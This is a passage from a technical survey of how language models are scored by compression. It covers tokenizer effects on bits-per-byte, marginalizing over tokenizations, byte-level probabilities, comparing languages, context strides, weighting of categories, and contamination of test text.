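The same proof works for any two reversible tokenizers whose untrained models make different predictions. It assumes that a suitable copy exists, which is true if models can be of any size and kind, but may not be true within a single architecture.

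BPB meets the first two requirements but not the third, and log-perplexity meets only the first. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score from its BPB would make the untrained models tie, but it would then give different scores to systems that make identical predictions.

One defense of BPB is that a model and its tokenizer work as a pair, and BPB correctly scores the pair. Schaeffer and Koyejo largely concede this, since they accept that BPB measures how many bits the pair needs to encode a text. For ranking finished models, the defense seems right. Nobody can use a model without its tokenizer, and a vocabulary that suits English contains information about English. An untrained model with such a vocabulary predicts English better than one that reads single bytes, and there seems to be no reason for a measure of prediction to score the two equally. It would be a worse fault to give different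 scores to systems that make the same predictions.

Researchers who study tokenizers often want to know whether a new tokenizer helps the network learn. A lower bits-per-byte (BPB) score doesn't show that it does, because the vocabulary may account for the gain. Schaeffer and Koyejo also found that, among models differing mainly in their tokenizers, BPB was only weakly related to task scores.

### The unigram-normalized loss

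Some researchers have used another correction, which Roh and colleagues proposed in 2020 and Tao and colleagues adopted in 2024 to study how large a vocabulary should be. It compares the model's probability for each token, p, with the token's overall frequency in text, f:

unigram-normalized loss = average of −log₂(p ÷ f) over the tokens

The loss divides the probability the model gives each token by the token's frequency, to compensate for long, rare tokens being harder to guess. If a word makes up 5% of all tokens and the model gives it a probability of 50%, the token contributes −3.3 bits, where lower is better. The frequencies amount to a unigram model, which predicts each token without looking at the preceding text, and the loss measures how much the language model improves on it.

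Both groups regarded the result as insensitive to the vocabulary. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it equals

bytes per token × (BPB of the model − BPB of the unigram model)

Every part of this expression changes with the tokenizer, and bytes per token brings back the division by tokens that BPB was supposed to remove. Suppose two systems both encode a 1,000-byte text in 600 bits. The first uses 250 tokens, and its unigram model needs 2,250 bits. The second uses 200 tokens, and its unigram model needs 2,100 bits. The first system improves on its unigram model by 1,650 bits, or 6.6 per token, and the second by 1,500 bits, or 7.5 per token. The second gets the better score, although both encode the text equally well.

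To support the measure, Tao and colleagues reported that it had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across their models. On a single text, bits per character is BPB multiplied by a constant, so the measure's correlation with BPB would be the same. However, the models ranged from 33 million to 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters. Larger models do better on both measures, so mixing the sizes would produce a high correlation even if the measures disagreed about every vocabulary.

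To check this, Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 data points off the published chart and worked out which model size each belonged to. Within single sizes, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48, but these figures are unreliable because each size has few points. After subtracting each size's average, they pooled all 56 points and found a correlation of 0.057. Errors in reading the chart can't explain the drop, since shifting the points at random by up to one pixel kept the correlation between 0.046 and 0.067.

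A developer would also choose a different vocabulary size depending on the measure. For every model size, bits per character was lowest at the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens. The unigram-normalized loss was lowest at vocabularies of between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens.

Tao and colleagues tested one of their recommendations on ordinary tasks. For a model of about three billion parameters, their formula gave a vocabulary of 35,000 tokens, and a model with that vocabulary scored 0.6 percentage points higher on average than one with 32,000. But the formula predicts almost no difference in loss between the two, and the comparison used only one trained model with each vocabulary. Schaeffer and Koyejo also found a units error in the published code. Correcting it lowered the recommended vocabulary to about 20,000 tokens, though vocabularies from 10,000 to 64,000 fitted the data nearly as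 well.

### One text, many tokenizations

The usual way of calculating BPB has another flaw, which affects even a single model with a single tokenizer. It counts only the probability of the token sequence that the tokenizer produces, although the model could produce the same string through other sequences. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a vocabulary of six tokens: *a*, *b*, *c*, *ab*, *ca* and *cab*. The tokenizer turns the string "cab" into the single token *cab*, but the model also gives some probability to *ca* and *b*, to *c* and *ab*, and to the three single letters. The model's true probability for "cab" is the sum of all four probabilities.

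Suppose the single token *cab* has a probability of 0.120, and the three other ways of splitting the word into tokens have probabilities of 0.003, 0.001 and 0.001. The usual calculation uses only the 0.120 and gives 3.06 bits. The four probabilities add up to 0.125, which gives exactly 3 bits. Because the usual calculation leaves out part of the probability, it can only overstate the number of bits needed.

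Cao and Rimell argue that evaluators should use the marginal probability, the sum of the probabilities of all possible tokenizations of a text, since a model shouldn't score worse because its tokenizer split the text poorly. For example, a tokenizer might cut a word across its meaningful parts. But the number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so nobody can add up all their probabilities.

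Both teams therefore estimate the sum from a sample. A program draws tokenizations at random, divides the model's probability for each one by the chance of drawing it, and averages the results. The division corrects for some tokenizations being drawn more often than others. With a small sample, the estimate can still be poor. On English Wikipedia, one of Cao and Rimell's simpler methods gave a perplexity of 61.09 per word, compared with 60.22 from the usual calculation. The true sum can't give a higher perplexity than the usual calculation, because it includes the tokenizer's own split. When the researchers put that split into every sample, the perplexity fell to 59.82.

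One study tested models trained on English and German news, using 128 tokenizations per document. Counting the alternative tokenizations made almost no difference on held-out news. The effect was larger on text unlike the training data, with perplexity falling by up to 1.9% on English abstracts of scientific papers and by 0.9% on German web pages. The savings in bits were only about 0.4% and 0.2%.

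Chirkova and colleagues measured the effect directly in bits per character, for GPT-2 and for BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their sampling method uses the language model itself to propose likely splits, so it works with any tokenizer. These are some of their results:

| Model and text | Usual calculation | Counting alternatives | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 0.942 | 0.939 | 0.30% |
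| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 1.108 | 1.103 | 0.45% |
| GPT-2, Twitter posts | 1.961 | 1.930 | 1.56% |
| GPT-2, speech transcripts | 1.023 | 1.003 | 1.99% |
| BLOOM, speech transcripts | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.23% |
| BLOOM, French | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.10% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 1.243 | 1.227 | 1.31% |
| BLOOM, C++ code | 0.605 | 0.599 | 0.98% |

The reduction was usually below 0.5%, and common words contributed almost nothing to it. For about 90% of the words in the Wikipedia sample, GPT-2 put more than 99.9% of the probability on the tokenizer's own split. The exceptions were long, rare words such as "temnospondyls" (a group of extinct amphibians), for which the other splits together could be more probable than the tokenizer's.

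An error of this size rarely matters when models are far apart. Neighbouring models in the Qwen3.5 series, for instance, differ by 4% or more on Tan and colleagues' news articles. But the error doesn't always cancel between models. On the speech transcripts, counting the alternatives narrows BLOOM's lead over GPT-2 from 0.121 to 0.103 bits per character, or by about 15%. BLOOM still ranks first of the two, but the order could change for models with closer scores.

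An evaluator can also forbid the alternative splits instead of counting them. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) regard probability on splits that the tokenizer never produces as a mistake, since no such split can appear in the training data. One of their corrections is applied at each step as the model runs. It sets the probability of any token that would create an impossible sequence to zero, then scales up the rest so that the total is 1. They proved that this can't make the code longer. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it reduced the average code length of a WikiText passage from 248.2 to 245.8 bits, or by 1.0%. On a collection of older news text, the reduction was too small to show in the first decimal place.

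The other correction multiplies the probability of every possible text by the same factor, which saves the same number of bits on each. For the same Llama model, the saving was about 1.4 bits. This implies that only about 40% of the texts the model would write from scratch are split into tokens in a way the tokenizer could have produced. A single impossible pair of tokens disqualifies even a long text, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

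### Probabilities byte by byte

Models with different tokenizers would be easier to compare if each could predict the next byte instead of the next token. But simply tokenizing the text so far and having the model continue it works badly when the text stops partway through a token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that stops at "Hello wor". The one-billion-parameter OLMo2 model gives the continuation "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, because " world" was always a single token in its training data and "ld" never followed " wor". If the text stops at "Hello" instead, the model gives " world" a probability of 0.03, about sixty times as high.

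Their method, ByteSampler, goes back far enough to avoid the artificial break. It lists every token sequence that the tokenizer could produce for a text beginning with the given bytes, including sequences whose last token runs past the end of those bytes. It then adds up the probabilities of the sequences that share the same next byte. The list stays short because the way BPE splits a text at any point depends on only a limited stretch of the text ahead. Preparing a passage of 100 characters took the equivalent of 24.2 tokens of computation on average, compared with 23.5 for ordinary use of the model. Listing all sequences, including those the tokenizer could not produce, would have taken about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens.

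The researchers then had OLMo2 predict the next character of English documents cut off at random points. Feeding in the text up to the cut gave 6.94 bits per character, while ByteSampler gave 0.87, close to the 0.85 from ordinary token predictions. On Chinese text with a small Qwen3 model, the corresponding figures were 5.47, 3.43 and 3.50. Cutting a document in the middle of a word can therefore worsen the prediction at the cut far more than the choice between one tokenization and many. The effect on the average score shrinks as the text gets longer, because only the predictions near the cut get worse.

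Hayase and colleagues call the method exact, except that it ignores any probability on token sequences that the tokenizer never produces. For a complete text, it therefore leaves out the alternative splits that Cao and Rimell want to count. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) had earlier described another way to convert a token model into an equivalent byte model. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of 14 tokenizers, tried that conversion on one of its models and reports that 40 examples took several hours, compared with a few minutes for a standard evaluation. The conversion also lowered the model's performance on ordinary inputs.

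Much of the newer work comes from distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another's predictions. If the two models have different tokenizers, bytes give them a common unit. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) describes a compromise between using one split of the text into tokens and using all possible splits. A program follows several likely splits at once, adds up their predictions for the next byte, and drops any split whose probability falls too far below that of the best one.

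Scoring only the split that the tokenizer produced takes less computation but can miss part of the text's probability. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) uses the example of a text that begins with the token "is". Predicting the next byte from what follows that token leaves out longer tokens that begin with the same letters, such as "isu" and "isk". The paper proposes adding an end-of-token symbol, so that "is" followed by the symbol can't be confused with the start of a longer token. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) uses only a single split in some cases and notes that the result is a lower bound on the probability, which gives an upper bound on the code length.

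## Choosing, cutting and averaging the test text

The same model and tokenizer can get a different score if the evaluator tests on other text, feeds the text to the model in shorter pieces, or averages the results another way. Any of these choices can change which of two models scores better.

### The kind of text

In the July 2026 test by Tan and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 compressed English fiction, news and encyclopedia articles slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, but Llama 2 compressed scientific papers and code much worse. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, about two years before Qwen3 came out.

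| Text | Llama 2 13B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| English fiction | 9.85% | 9.89% |
| News | 7.99% | 8.35% |
| English encyclopedia | 7.71% | 7.90% |
| Non-English encyclopedia | 8.38% | 7.66% |
| Computer science papers | 7.79% | 6.98% |
| Mathematics papers | 7.07% | 5.93% |
| Python code | 5.62% | 4.52% |
| C++ code | 4.37% | 3.44% |

Qwen3 needs 4.5% more bits than Llama 2 for the news, but Llama 2 needs 19% more for the mathematics papers and 27% more for the C++ code. An evaluator who tested only news articles would have picked Llama 2, the older model. The most likely explanation is that the two companies trained on different mixtures of text. Measurements that Huang and colleagues published in 2024 show the same pattern. Llama 2 13B needed 0.581 bits per character on web pages and the first 14-billion-parameter Qwen needed 0.620, while on Python code Llama 2 needed 0.334 and Qwen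 0.285.

The measured gap between two models also depends on the choice of text. In Tan and colleagues' tables, the code length under the largest Qwen3.5 base model is 22% shorter than under the smallest for fiction, and 39% shorter for C++.

Across all 80 models, those that compress one kind of text well usually compress the others well too. Between pairs of the five types of text (scientific papers, code, encyclopedia articles, news and fiction), the correlations range from 0.803 to 0.969. Much of this agreement comes from size, because large models do better on everything. After an adjustment for size, scientific papers still correlate strongly with code (0.838), and news with fiction (0.812), but the correlation between code and news is −0.015. Among models of similar size, a good score on news is therefore no guide to the score on code. (The paper's main text describes the adjustment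 as one for overall score, while a figure caption describes it as one for size. Only the caption fits the numbers. Deviations from an overall average have to cancel out across the types, yet those for encyclopedia articles correlate positively with all four others.)

Sampling error is a smaller problem if the test text is long enough. Huang and colleagues drew three samples of 131 million characters from one pool of web pages, and a model's score had a standard deviation of about 0.002 bits per character across them, or roughly a third of a percent. The models' scores seem to rise or fall together depending on the sample. For each of the 18 models tested, the average over the three samples was equal to its score in the main experiment or up to 0.002 higher. The gap between two models on the same text should therefore vary less than their scores do.

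Preparing the text also changes the score. Huang and colleagues converted mathematics papers from LaTeX, a typesetting language full of formatting commands, to Markdown, which uses far fewer. Such commands are easy to predict, so keeping them would probably have lowered the number of bits per character. Even text that looks identical on screen can differ in its bytes. In Unicode, the standard list of characters, "é" can be either one character of two bytes or an "e" followed by a separate accent, three bytes in total. To avoid this ambiguity, Tan and colleagues convert all text to NFC, a standard form that uses the single character.

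### Comparing languages

Bits per byte (BPB) can rank models on a given text, but it can't rank languages, because UTF-8 uses more bytes per character for some scripts than for others. Characters from ASCII, an older standard, take one byte each, and all others take two to four. *MYTE* (2024) attributes these differences to the gradual development of the standards. Brahmic scripts, such as those used for Hindi and Burmese, take three or four bytes per character, as Chinese does.

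Some scripts make up for this by using fewer characters. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) measures the net effect using parallel texts, which are translations of the same content into different languages. It defines a language's byte premium as the size of its version in bytes divided by the size of the English version. Across 1,155 languages, the premium ranges from below 0.75 to above 5, with Burmese at 5.10.

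Suppose an English text takes 1,000 bytes and a model encodes it in 600 bits, for a BPB of 0.60. The Burmese version takes 5,100 bytes. If the model needs 1,800 bits for it, three times as many as for the English, BPB is still only 0.35. Judged by BPB, Burmese appears easier for the model, although the model predicts it far worse.

The same thing happens with ordinary compression programs. Arnett and colleagues found that a language whose text takes 4.0 times as many bytes as English takes only about 1.7 times as many after gzip has compressed both. Its compressed file is larger than the English one, but its compression rate is about 0.43 times the English rate (1.7 ÷ 4.0).

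Counting characters instead of bytes doesn't solve the problem. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the Czech word *puč* and its German equivalent, *Putsch*. If a model assigns the two words the same probability, the German one gets half as many bits per character, because German spells the last sound with four letters and Czech with one.

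One proposal is to divide the code length of every translation by the number of characters in the English version. In a test on speeches from the European Parliament in 21 languages, a small neural network needed 0.78 bits per French character and 0.85 bits per English character, so French looked easier to predict. When both were divided by the number of English characters, French needed 0.92 bits and English still needed 0.85, which reversed the order.

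Researchers later proposed two other measures for parallel texts. Information parity, which Tsvetkov and Kipnis introduced in 2024, divides the code length of the English version by that of the translation, so higher is better. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) recommends the total code length, without dividing it by anything. The table applies all three measures to a 1,000-character English text that a model encodes in 600 bits and a Turkish translation that it encodes in 750.

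| Measure | Calculation | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per English character | code length ÷ characters in the English version | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Information parity | English code length ÷ code length | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Total code length | no division | 600 | 750 |

For a single model and text, the three measures rank the languages in the same order, because only the code length of the translation varies. They can rank models differently, because information parity also depends on how well each model compresses English. If further training on Turkish makes the model worse at English and the English text now takes 690 bits, parity rises from 0.80 to 0.92 with no improvement in Turkish. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) avoids this by taking the English code length from a separate English model.

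*Apples to Apples?* tests these measures with 50 small models, five for each of ten languages, trained on translations of the same texts. A language's BPB correlated at −0.94 with the number of bytes in its test text, and its bits per character correlated at −0.81 with the number of characters. Chinese, which has short texts by either count, scored worst on both measures. Total code length correlated at only 0.14 with bytes and −0.38 with characters. Neither of these correlations is statistically significant, though with ten languages only a strong correlation would be.

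A second test used the multilingual model BLOOM, whose developers documented its training data. Only total code length ranked the four languages tested in order of their share of that data. Chinese ranked last by BPB, despite having the second-largest share. Russian ranked first by perplexity because BLOOM's tokenizer breaks it into many short tokens that are easy to guess, even though the training data contained very little Russian.

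Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) object in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* that parallel texts fix the meaning but not the wording, and that code length depends on the wording. "Do you know how to play chess" and "Can you play chess" are both fair translations of the same Spanish question. In their hypothetical example, the Spanish has a perplexity of 20 and the English versions have 22 and 18, so the choice of translation determines which language looks harder.

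*Apples to Apples?* responds with an experiment on English news and two independent German translations. The researchers made two more German sets by choosing the lower-scoring translation of each sentence for one and the higher-scoring translation for the other. English had a shorter total code length than all four German sets. The ranking was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer but settled at around 500. This answers the objection for chance differences in wording, at least in one pair of languages. More sentences wouldn't correct for translators' consistent habits, such as the tendency to make translations simpler than originals. Cotterell and colleagues warn that this tendency may have favored the other languages in their comparison with English. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) compared several Bible translations within German, French and English, and attributed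 less than half of the variance in its difficulty estimates to translators' style.

Even when the test texts are perfect translations of each other, one may need a longer code either because the model is bad at that language or because the language is harder to predict. Cotterell and colleagues' network needed 1.05 bits per English character for Finnish, which has many word endings. When they replaced every word with its dictionary form, Finnish needed only 0.79 and English 0.83. The endings account for the gap between the two languages, but the experiment doesn't show whether they carry extra information or follow patterns that the network failed to learn.

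### Blocks and strides

A model can use only a limited stretch of preceding text, its context window, to predict the next token, so evaluators have to cut longer documents into blocks. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a window of 2,048 tokens. The first block covers tokens 1 to 2,048, the second 2,049 to 4,096, and the third the remaining 404. The evaluator puts a start marker before the document so that the first token can be scored. The model predicts token 2,049 from only the token just before it, although 2,048 tokens precede it in the document.

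The first tokens of every block therefore take more bits, a problem that *Shortformer* (2020) called the "early token curse". It favours models with long windows, because they need fewer blocks. It can also mislead researchers about the reason for an improvement. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced a way of handling word positions that lowered perplexity on longer inputs, but its own analysis attributed most of the gain to having fewer tokens near the start of a block.

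The usual remedy is to overlap the blocks. The evaluator moves the block forward by a fixed number of tokens, called the stride, and counts only the tokens that earlier blocks haven't covered. With eight words and blocks of four, a stride of four takes two runs of the model and a stride of one takes five. The total is still a valid code length, because each token counts once and the model predicts it only from earlier text.

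A shorter stride gives each token more context but requires more computation. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) uses strides ranging from 10 tokens, for a window of about 2,000, to 400 tokens, for a window of about 64,000. Nearly every token then gets almost the full window, but this takes 160 to 200 times as many runs as using no overlap. Huang and colleagues used blocks of 1,900 tokens and a stride of 512 for all models. This takes just under four times as many runs as using no overlap, and every token after the first block has at least 1,388 tokens before it. They chose 1,900 because all their benchmark questions fit into 2,048 tokens, so a longer window would have improved compression without helping the models answer the questions.

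Blocks with the same number of tokens can hold different amounts of text for different models. On Tan and colleagues' news articles, the average token covers between 3.99 and 4.83 bytes, depending on the model, so a block of 1,900 tokens holds about 7,600 bytes for one model and 9,200 for another. On non-English encyclopedia articles, the average ranges from 1.88 to 4.17 bytes per token, so some models would get more than twice as much text as others.

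Tan and colleagues instead equalize the text. They shorten each sample until it has at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, and they give every model the same shortened sample. For English news, a sample can be about 14,000 bytes long. The first few tokens still take many bits to encode, but they come from the start of the same text for every model.

Evaluators also differ in what text the model sees before each document. The program in *LLM Compression* joins all the samples into one long sequence and then cuts it into blocks, so the model starts most documents with the end of an unrelated one in its context window. This may help it less than a clean start, or even mislead it.

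### Long documents

A limit of 3,584 tokens hides differences that appear only in longer texts. For a separate test, Tan and colleagues took 500 papers from each of four scientific categories, kept up to 32,768 bytes (32 KiB) of each, and measured how the compression rate of 54 models changed over that length.

Because tokenizers cut the text in different places, the researchers convert scores per token into scores per byte. They divide each token's bits equally among its bytes, so a four-byte token that takes 6 bits contributes 1.5 bits to each of four positions. They then average over all documents that reach a given position, such as byte 20,000, to get a figure they can compare across models.

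They looked most closely at three models of seven to eight billion parameters. Qwen3-8B uses attention, which lets a model draw on every earlier token in its window. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B is recurrent, which means it condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory that it updates with each token. Falcon-H1-7B is a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers.

| Model | Change in compression rate per doubling of position | Total drop from 1–2 KiB to 16–32 KiB |
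|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1 (hybrid) | −0.454 points | 1.807 points |
| Qwen3 (attention) | −0.426 points | 1.700 points |
| RWKV7 (recurrent) | −0.314 points | 1.266 points |

RWKV7, Qwen3 and Falcon-H1 all compress later parts of a paper better than earlier parts, but their ranking changes. Between 1 and 2 KiB into a paper, RWKV7 has the lowest rate, 0.067 percentage points below Qwen3, and Falcon-H1 has the highest. Between 16 and 32 KiB, Falcon-H1 is 0.082 points below Qwen3, and RWKV7 is 0.367 points above it. A recurrent model is expected to fall behind later in a long document because its fixed-size memory can hold only a limited amount of the text.

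The length of the training sequences may matter as well as the architecture. Tan and colleagues also tested older RWKV7 models trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 16,384. Between short and long positions, the older models lost 0.41 to 0.65 points relative to Qwen3, and the newer ones 0.33 to 0.55. Longer training sequences probably account for some of that difference, although the newer models may have changed in other ways too.

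More context is only part of the reason the compression rate drops. The later bytes come from a different part of each paper, which may be easier or harder to predict than the introduction, and they come only from long papers. This matters less when comparing models, because all the models are tested on the same bytes.

The main comparison uses shorter texts on a wider range of subjects. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B has an overall rate of 6.71% there, ahead of Qwen3-8B at 6.80% and Falcon-H1-7B at 6.95%. That ranking is a poor guide for choosing a model to work through long scientific papers.

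### Averaging the results

Within a category, Tan and colleagues divide the total code length by the total original size, so a long article counts for more than a short one. Averaging each article's rate instead would give more influence to short articles, which tend to compress worse because the model has less context.

For the overall score, they take a plain average of the 14 category rates, but for their analysis of model size they pool all the bytes. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test contains 90,000 bytes of news and 10,000 bytes of code:

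| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| News | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| Code | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Equal weight per category | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| Weighted by bytes | 7.70% | 7.96% |

Model B wins if the two categories are weighted equally, but model A wins if they are weighted by their size in bytes. In the results of *LLM Compression*, for example, Qwen1.5-14B beats the 30-billion-parameter Llama on the plain average of web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, by 0.4512 bits per character to 0.4516. Weighting the three by the number of characters Huang and colleagues collected for each gives web pages more influence and puts Llama ahead, by 0.464 to 0.470.

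An equally weighted average also depends on how the evaluator divides the text into categories. Ten of Tan and colleagues' 14 categories are scientific papers or code, while news and fiction have one each. When all 14 categories count equally, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 has a lower (better) compression ratio than the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, at 6.53% against 6.57%. If the five text types count equally instead, Mistral-Nemo has the lower ratio, at 7.33% against 7.51%.

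A category in which models differ widely also has more influence on the ranking than its weight suggests. Rates run from 6.09% to 18.95% for non-English encyclopedia articles, but only from 6.43% to 10.37% for biology papers. OLMo-3-32B ties with Llama 3.1 8B at 6.79% overall, despite being four times as large. On the non-English articles, its rate is 9.24% and Llama's is 7.45%. Without that category, OLMo compresses better overall, at 6.60% against Llama's 6.74%. A reader who needs a model only for English text would therefore do better to compare rates in the relevant categories than overall scores.

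## Contamination and the use of newly published text

All these comparisons assume that the models have not seen the test text. If a model has memorized a passage, it gives each next token a probability close to 1, and the passage takes almost no bits to encode. The score improves, but the model is no better at predicting text it has not seen.

### Why a small leak matters

Suppose a model compresses a test set to 6.5% of its original size and then memorizes 2% of the bytes perfectly. If those bytes were of average difficulty, they took up 2% of the compressed file, so the compression ratio falls by 0.13 percentage points. In the July 2026 results of Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B reached 6.45% and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model reached 6.53%, a difference of 0.08 points. The smaller model could close that gap by memorizing about 1.2% of the test set.

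Models seldom memorize a text perfectly after seeing it once, but even one exposure makes its tokens slightly more probable. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this increase in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They paired documents by source, length and difficulty, and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute's own model, which had the same training data apart from the added documents, served as the control.

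Across 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, a single exposure lowered the log-perplexity by an average of 0.022 nats per token. At 4.4 bytes per token, this equals about 0.09 points of compression rate. A model that had read the whole test set once would therefore gain about as much as the difference between those two Qwen models. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. For scientific papers, eight copies lowered the log-perplexity by 0.16 nats (about 0.65 points) and 32 copies by 0.73 nats (about 3 points).

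Later training erased much of the effect. Documents inserted near the start kept at most a fifth of their initial gain. But documents inserted near the end produced a smaller initial gain, because developers make smaller adjustments to a model as training finishes. These two differences nearly cancelled out, so an early leak improved the final score about as much as a late one. This might not hold under a different training schedule.

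Much smaller models can gain far more from a single copy. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text plus up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. They estimated from the models trained without copies that no amount of computation would bring the log-perplexity on MATH below 3.594. Almost all the models trained with one copy were below that. With 316 copies, the estimated floor was 0.035.

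When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones, which solved almost none. The large effect of one copy is probably partly due to the short training. MATH has about 1.4 million tokens, which is 0.2% of the tokens the smallest model was trained on, while each of Banaei and colleagues' documents was a tiny part of 50 billion tokens. Adding fresh text to the training data also made the heavily contaminated models worse at predicting MATH, because the copies then made up a smaller share of the data.

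### Copies, near copies and similar text

Famous books are the clearest case of exact copying, since they appear in full on many websites. *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (2026) describes a compressor based on Meta's Llama 3 that shrank a well-known public-domain book about 20 to 1. It shrank news from December 2025, after the model's training, only 10.7 to 1. Genre is unlikely to explain the difference, because all 25 models in Tan and colleagues' main comparison compress new fiction less well than new news.

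Near copies are harder to exclude. The developers of RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages, left out Wikipedia's own site. Yet Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data* that a model trained only on RefinedWeb was best at predicting versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020. RefinedWeb still contained Wikipedia text that other sites had copied.

Training on a partial copy of the test text can still help a model a good deal. Banaei and colleagues trained their model on the LaTeX source of some papers and then tested it on text extracted from the PDFs of the same papers. The gain was about 35% of the gain on the LaTeX itself, with a margin of error from 10% to 53%.

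The usual program for finding near copies, MinHash, computes groups of numerical fingerprints for each document and flags two documents if every fingerprint in any one group matches. The chance that a single fingerprint matches equals the overlap between the documents. With r groups of b fingerprints each,

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − overlap^b)^r

*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a setting of 40 groups of 20. By this formula, it catches 99% of pairs that overlap by 90%. (The paper gives 92.5%, which is the result for 20 groups.) But it catches only about 3% of pairs that overlap by 70%, which could still share long passages word for word.

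Boilerplate, such as the license notice at the top of a program file, is another kind of near copy. A new file may begin with a notice that appeared thousands of times in every model's training data. All the models can encode it in almost no bits, so it mostly reduces the measured differences between them. Removing duplicate documents does not remove boilerplate, because the rest of each file is different.

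A model can also do well because it trained on text similar to the test, even if it never saw the test itself. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, about 61 million of the 67 million inserted tokens came from arXiv papers. The model then improved by 0.042 nats per token on other arXiv papers, which neither it nor the control had seen. Inserting a particular paper once improved its prediction of that paper by only a further 0.023 nats. Inserted text amounting to about 0.12% of the training tokens therefore helped more than one exposure to the paper itself.

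The model does predict unfamiliar papers better, but this improvement is not evidence of greater general ability. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on program code. The seven-billion-parameter version compressed code from 2023 to 3.48% of its original size, compared with 4.46% for Llama 2, and solved far more programming problems. It was much worse at compressing Wikipedia text, reaching 9.37% compared with 7.54% for Llama 2.

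In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025 to find out which had contributed more to progress. They avoided log-perplexity on a fixed text because it would have favored whichever dataset most resembled that text. Instead, they used ten sets of mostly multiple-choice questions, although this made the results noisier. They found that better data had reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs by a factor of 3.7.

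Those figures are also a reason not to dismiss every gain that comes from data. Better data made the models better at answering questions, so a developer whose new dataset lowers the log-perplexity may well have built a more capable model. But the score could also have improved merely because the dataset looks more like the test, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Schaeffer and colleagues' single copy of MATH may have worked partly by resemblance, since it showed the models what competition solutions look like. Further training on MATH's separate practice problems also lowered the clean models' log-perplexity on the test problems.

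### Testing on text from after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorized text written after its training cutoff, the date when its developers finished collecting training data. Li and colleagues used this to compare memorization with prediction. They collected text from every month between January 2017 and November 2023 and measured how well 14 models compressed it.

They used front-page BBC news, arXiv papers, code files from 75 GitHub projects, and monthly versions of 500 Wikipedia articles. They included only code files that were new or had changed by more than half. They also tried images and audio, which the models compressed badly. They treated 2023 as the period after training for every model, because many developers hadn't published a cutoff. The table gives some of the compression rates for 2017–2022 and for 2023.

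| Model | Wikipedia | News | Code | arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 7.42% → 7.75% | 8.13% → 8.53% | 4.16% → 4.45% | 9.28% → 9.19% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.53% → 7.64% | 7.43% → 7.83% | 3.95% → 4.04% | 8.46% → 8.37% |
| LLaMA 65B | 3.57% → 4.67% | 7.24% → 7.99% | 3.30% → 3.76% | 8.39% → 8.38% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.37% → 4.00% | 6.66% → 7.37% | 3.50% → 3.77% | 8.30% → 8.24% |
| gzip | 37.78% → 37.66% | 36.49% → 37.29% | 17.94% → 16.21% | 33.07% → 33.00% |

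The four language models compressed the 2023 versions of Wikipedia, news and code less well than the older ones. On Wikipedia, compression worsened most for the largest models. LLaMA 65B needed 31% more bits for the 2023 versions (the paper's text gives 20%, which doesn't match its table), while LLaMA 7B needed only 4% more. Larger models memorize more, so their compression worsens more when the text changes. The date of the text can also reverse a ranking. LLaMA 7B compressed the older Wikipedia versions better than Mistral 7B, but Mistral compressed the 2023 versions better.

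The best evidence that the cutoff matters comes from comparing LLaMA with Llama 2. The two performed about equally on news up to 2020, roughly where LLaMA's training data ends. After that, LLaMA's compression rate rose sharply, while Llama 2's stayed steady until its own cutoff in September 2022 and then rose too. A change in the difficulty of the news can't explain the difference, because both models were tested on the same articles.

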